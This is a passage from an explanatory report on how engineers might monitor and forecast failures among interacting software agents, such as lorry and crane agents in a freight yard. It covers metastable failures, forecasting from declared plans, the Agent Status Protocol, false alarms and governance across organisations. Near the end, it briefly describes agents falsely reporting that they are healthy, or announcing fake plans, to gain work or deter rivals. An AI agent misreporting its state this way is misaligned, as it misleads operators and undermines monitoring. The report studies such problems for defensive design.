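| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
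| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, attempted requests roughly tripled and useful work fell by about 90%. A difference of one second or two percentage points in the trigger determined whether the system recovered, so a monitor could hardly have predicted the outcome from the trigger's size. Spare capacity is easier to measure beforehand, and more of it prevented the failure.

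Load alone can mislead engineers once a failure has begun. When a service began to fail during a stress test at Twitter, operators reduced its load in stages. When the load was more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level, the queue was still over 50% longer than it had been then, and the success rate was still falling. The success rate eventually stopped falling but stayed too low until operators restarted the service. The long queue filled the memory, and clearing memory took processing time, which made the queue longer. Comparing the queue with its usual length at the same load would have exposed the problem. Twitter's standard tools did not measure this queue, so the researchers had to calculate its average length from other data.

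A monitor that adds up queues on several machines also needs a consistent snapshot. Otherwise, it may count a request twice or miss one that is in transit.

Designers can look for metastable faults before a system runs. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* considers components that would each settle down if their neighbours behaved well. A metastable fault is a loop in which each component's attempt to recover can set back the next one. Under the paper's assumptions, every metastable failure requires such a loop. Designers can therefore check the components in pairs, note which actions of one can harm the other, and see whether those actions form a loop.

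A loop does not always cause a failure. In the paper's simulation, a server could answer 35 requests per step and normally received 30 new ones. Clients repeated unanswered requests every four steps. The system recovered from a small surge but not from a larger one. After the larger surge, the server spent much of its time on repeats of requests it had already answered. Serving new requests before repeats can prevent the failure and, unlike making clients wait longer between repeats, does not delay the clients.

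Other researchers are building tools to find the conditions under which a system is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators and service emulators, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) uses a simple model to predict whether a system has any metastable states. An engineer could use such tools to decide how many repeats to allow, but not to predict when a trigger will come.

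### Forecasts from declared plans

Some incidents have a date, because agents have already decided to use the same thing at the same time. Valckenaers, Hadeli and colleagues (2006), in *Emergent short-term forecasting through ant colony engineering in coordination and control systems*, designed a way to reveal such plans without giving any agent a complete view. Holvoet and Valckenaers (2007), in *Exploiting the Environment for Coordinating Agent Intentions*, explain the steps, which would work like this in the freight yard:

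1. The crane and the loading dock each have an agent that keeps a schedule and answers "what if" questions.
2. A lorry's agent sends small programs along the possible routes through the yard. Each one asks how long the lorry would have to wait if it arrived at a certain time.
3. The lorry's agent chooses a route and sends another program along it to announce the planned visits. The crane's agent adds the visit to its schedule, so the next lorry's agent gets a more accurate answer.
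4. An announcement expires unless the lorry's agent keeps renewing it, so the plans of crashed or redirected lorries soon disappear.

The researchers call the small programs ants because real ants leave scent trails that fade unless other ants renew them. In the double booking, agent A could have announced its plan at 8:40, before it wrote to the calendar, and agent B would have learned of it at 8:41. An announcement resembles a lease but doesn't guarantee the booking. The crane's agent may move a lorry's visit to make room for an urgent job, and the lorry's agent finds out when it next renews its announcement.

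To reveal the half-full trucks, agents would also have to announce destinations and spare space.

Holvoet and Valckenaers tested the method in a simulation of a real factory that makes parts for weaving machines. A tram carries the parts between machines and a warehouse. The real factory sent every part back to the warehouse after each step, because it had no up-to-date forecast of which machine would be free. When the simulated agents could send parts directly to the next machine, the tram made 30% fewer trips, total waiting time fell by about 5%, and use of the two busiest machines rose by one or two percentage points.

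Both simulations used the forecasting method, and only the second allowed direct trips. The results therefore show what the factory could do with a forecast, but they do not measure how accurate the forecasts were. The company kept the real factory's figures secret, so outsiders cannot compare the method with the existing system.

*Anticipatory Vehicle Routing using Delegate Multi-Agent Systems* (Weyns, Holvoet and Helleboogh) applied the same idea to 500 simulated vehicles near a congested junction outside Brussels. Vehicles that considered only distance crowded onto the motorway and queued for a long time, while those that considered only predicted waiting took long detours. Average travel times were shortest when vehicles gave equal weight to both.

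A forecast can also cause the crowding it is meant to prevent. If the crane's schedule shows a delay at nine o'clock, every lorry's agent may move to ten. Holvoet and Valckenaers therefore let an agent change its plan only if the improvement exceeds a threshold, and even then only with a certain probability. A few agents move first, and the rest can see the effect before deciding. In *Patterns of Delegate MAS*, Holvoet, Weyns and Valckenaers identify this kind of instability as a recurring problem in several similar systems, including ones that route data through networks.

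Amazon has instead tried to predict its warehouse robots' movements from past data. In 2025 its researchers described DeepFleet, a group of models trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of these robots. The models' predictions can give warning of congestion. The company expected DeepFleet to cut its robots' travel time by 10%, but this forecast was for the whole programme and does not show how many jams the models can predict.

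The researchers compared four model designs. The two most promising, with 97 million and 13 million parameters, modelled how nearby robots affect one another. Another, which treated the whole floor as an image, was less promising despite having about 900 million parameters. Even with data on the whole floor, it evidently helps to know which robots interact. Amazon also owns all the robots and knows their goals, an advantage few operators share.

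### What agents would have to report

A monitor for agents from different suppliers needs them to report information in a common form. Earlier failures in the yard suggest four kinds of information, and the need for the last two is easy to overlook:

| Information | Example | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Agent B is running but has made no progress for ten minutes | A stuck agent that others are waiting for |
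| Plans | Agent B intends to use the crane from nine to ten | A clash or a queue later that morning |
| Dependencies | Agent B holds the dock and needs the crane | A deadlock, or a delay that will spread |
| Readings | Agent B is relying on version 7 of the calendar | A decision based on stale information |

The draft standard *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) covers mainly the first row. It proposes that agents send short messages to a central server whenever their state changes. Each agent reports separately on whether it is running, how healthy it is, how its task is going, whether it has the turn to speak in a group conversation, and whether anyone has restricted it. These reports can therefore show that an agent is running and healthy but its task is waiting for a person's approval, which a simple check that the program is running would miss.

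Under the protocol, each agent also states how often it will send a signal that it is still running, called a heartbeat, and the server marks the agent as unreachable if the heartbeats stop. The operators in Ohio in 2003 had no such check on their alarm software. The server can also detect agents that are still running but no longer making progress. If a safety program or a human operator quarantines an agent, that decision overrides whatever the agent reports about itself.

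The protocol partly covers dependencies. An agent can report that it is waiting, and one of the protocol's aims is to show who is waiting for whom. This matters more as a system grows, because the number of possible pairwise links rises from 15 with 6 agents to 1,225 with 50. But the protocol leaves out the content of tasks, prompts and replies, and its stated scope does not include planned use of resources or the versions of records that agents have read.

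Just before the double booking, for example, the server would have shown A and B as running, healthy and working. The protocol is a sensible basis for detecting failed agents, but it would have to carry more information to help predict failures among agents that are working properly. Gosmar and colleagues present it as a proposal for discussion, and no standards body has endorsed it.

Leaving out content also keeps the server from holding a second copy of everybody's private messages, which makes it easier to persuade organisations to use it. An extension could keep much of this benefit by reporting only the resource, the time and the version number.

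### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if incidents are rare. Suppose that 1 period in 10,000 comes just before an incident. A monitor raises the alarm in 95% of those periods and in 1% of all others. In a million periods:

- 100 come before an incident, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

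Therefore, only 95 of the monitor's 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. If each period lasts a minute, the yard has an incident about once a week and more than 14 false alarms a day, so staff would probably stop responding to the alarms.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked every alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 47% of the alarms it confirmed would be right. But two monitors that use the same data are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

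Measures of vulnerability can reduce false alarms. Suppose the booking software is vulnerable 5% of the time, and 90% of incidents begin in those periods. If the monitor raises alarms only during those periods, with the same error rates, about 15% of its alarms will be right. It will miss incidents that begin at other times, but staff will have far fewer alarms to handle.

An alarm that is probably false can still be useful if responding to it costs little. If an incident costs €50,000 and a quick response always prevents it, it is worth spending up to about €470 to respond to an alarm that has a 0.9% chance of being right. Delaying some low-priority bookings for a minute might cost much less than that, while closing the yard would cost far more. A monitor with many false alarms should therefore trigger only cheap, reversible actions.

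*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* warns that unnecessary interventions can be nearly as harmful as doing nothing in safety-critical systems. In simulations of up to 100 agents, some of them hostile, its monitor took a median of 71 steps to detect a rule breach. The monitor could limit harm already under way, reducing harmful interactions by about 12% in the typical setting, but it did not forecast incidents.

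High forecast accuracy can hide how little a test shows about detecting incidents. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combined 20 measurements of working language-model agents into a health score out of 100 and forecast it eight hours ahead for six agent profiles over 15 days. The best method's forecasts were within ten points of the actual score 99.65% of the time. But the score stayed between 54 and 93, and the test included only two serious declines. Even a monitor that caught both could have a true detection rate as low as 16%.

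In 76.8% of cases, the same method correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. The score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would apparently have been just as accurate.

Successful warnings make a monitor's accuracy harder to measure. If an alarm leads the yard to delay some bookings and nothing goes wrong, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Operators can test a monitor on data from before they began responding to its alarms, or occasionally ignore alarms when an incident would do little harm.

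### Agents that belong to different organisations

All these methods are harder to use when several organisations own the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, so it can order them all to report their plans. Under *federated governance*, several organisations work in a shared environment with agreed rules. The yard could make reporting a condition of using the crane, but each carrier would still control its own agents. In *open environments*, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority can require anything. The institute's main point is that each organisation becomes less able to prevent failures from one tier to the next.

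Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because a carrier's plans reveal its customers, its prices and how busy it is. Forecasting from declared plans does not require carriers to share all of this. A lorry's agent can ask the crane's agent about waiting times without seeing a rival's bookings, and the crane's agent needs only a time and a duration. But whoever runs the crane's agent can see every booking, and a rival could learn a good deal by asking enough "what if" questions.

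Carriers may also have reasons to report falsely. A carrier can announce visits it does not intend to make, to frighten competitors away from the best hours. A deposit that it loses if its lorry does not arrive would discourage this. The Agent Status Protocol is partly meant to let operators send new work away from struggling agents, so a carrier paid per job also has a reason to report that its agents are fine. Heartbeats and independent observations limit such deception but cannot reveal a plan that a carrier keeps to itself. More data fields would not solve this, because the cause is conflicting incentives.

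A monitor also needs reliable information about which agents are active and whose they are. Without it, the monitor may count one agent several times, much as San Francisco's transportation authority apparently mistook repeated stops for separate robotaxis. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems, outside the agents themselves, to link an agent to a person or company accountable for it. It also proposes identifiers for individual agents, ways to certify an agent's properties, and channels for reporting incidents. With an identifier, the yard could at least contact the owner of an agent that was flooding the booking software.

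Incident reports from many organisations could supply the data that forecasting lacks. If each of a hundred yards has one serious incident a year, no yard can learn much from its own record, but together they have a hundred cases. However, a carrier that reports its near misses looks less safe than one that does not. A body that collected the reports and removed the names would reduce this disadvantage, although the reports would still need to show which agents interacted so that investigators could trace causes.

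### Accidents that nobody can foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents cannot be foreseen, however well people monitor a system. He thought this was true of systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that each event quickly causes the next, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because such a system can be expected to have them eventually, even if nobody can foresee a particular one.

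Perrow also argued that added safety devices can make a system less safe, because they create more interactions. In the 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, for example, an automatic failover meant to protect customers removed capacity they needed.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The group attributed the low number of serious accidents in these complex, fast-moving systems to training, backup arrangements and constant attention to small faults. Scott Sagan then examined near misses with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow than for the Berkeley group. A good safety record may partly reflect luck, and organisations can hide mistakes even from their own members.

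The sociologist Andrew Hopkins challenged Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also misread the situation. Some engineers understood the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In Hopkins's view, the accident was foreseeable, but organisations failed to share the information.

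Research on metastable failures supports part of each position. In the database experiment, a difference of one second determined whether the system recovered or collapsed. The researchers had built that system and knew the mechanism, but nobody could expect to predict such an outcome reliably in a large live system. However, the risk was visible beforehand in the high load and the rule for repeating requests, and reducing the load prevented the collapse.

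A monitor cannot use past data to learn about a kind of incident that has never happened. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) instead worked through imagined scenarios, including an electricity grid where trading agents all react in the same way and make prices unstable. Such exercises can help identify what to measure, but they cannot show how likely an event is, and they cover only events that somebody has thought of.

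Slack helps even with incidents nobody imagined. If the yard left 15 minutes free between crane bookings, there would be time to notice a late lorry or a faulty message before it affected the next job. The crane would do less work each day, so the owner would have to decide how much lost work the protection was worth.
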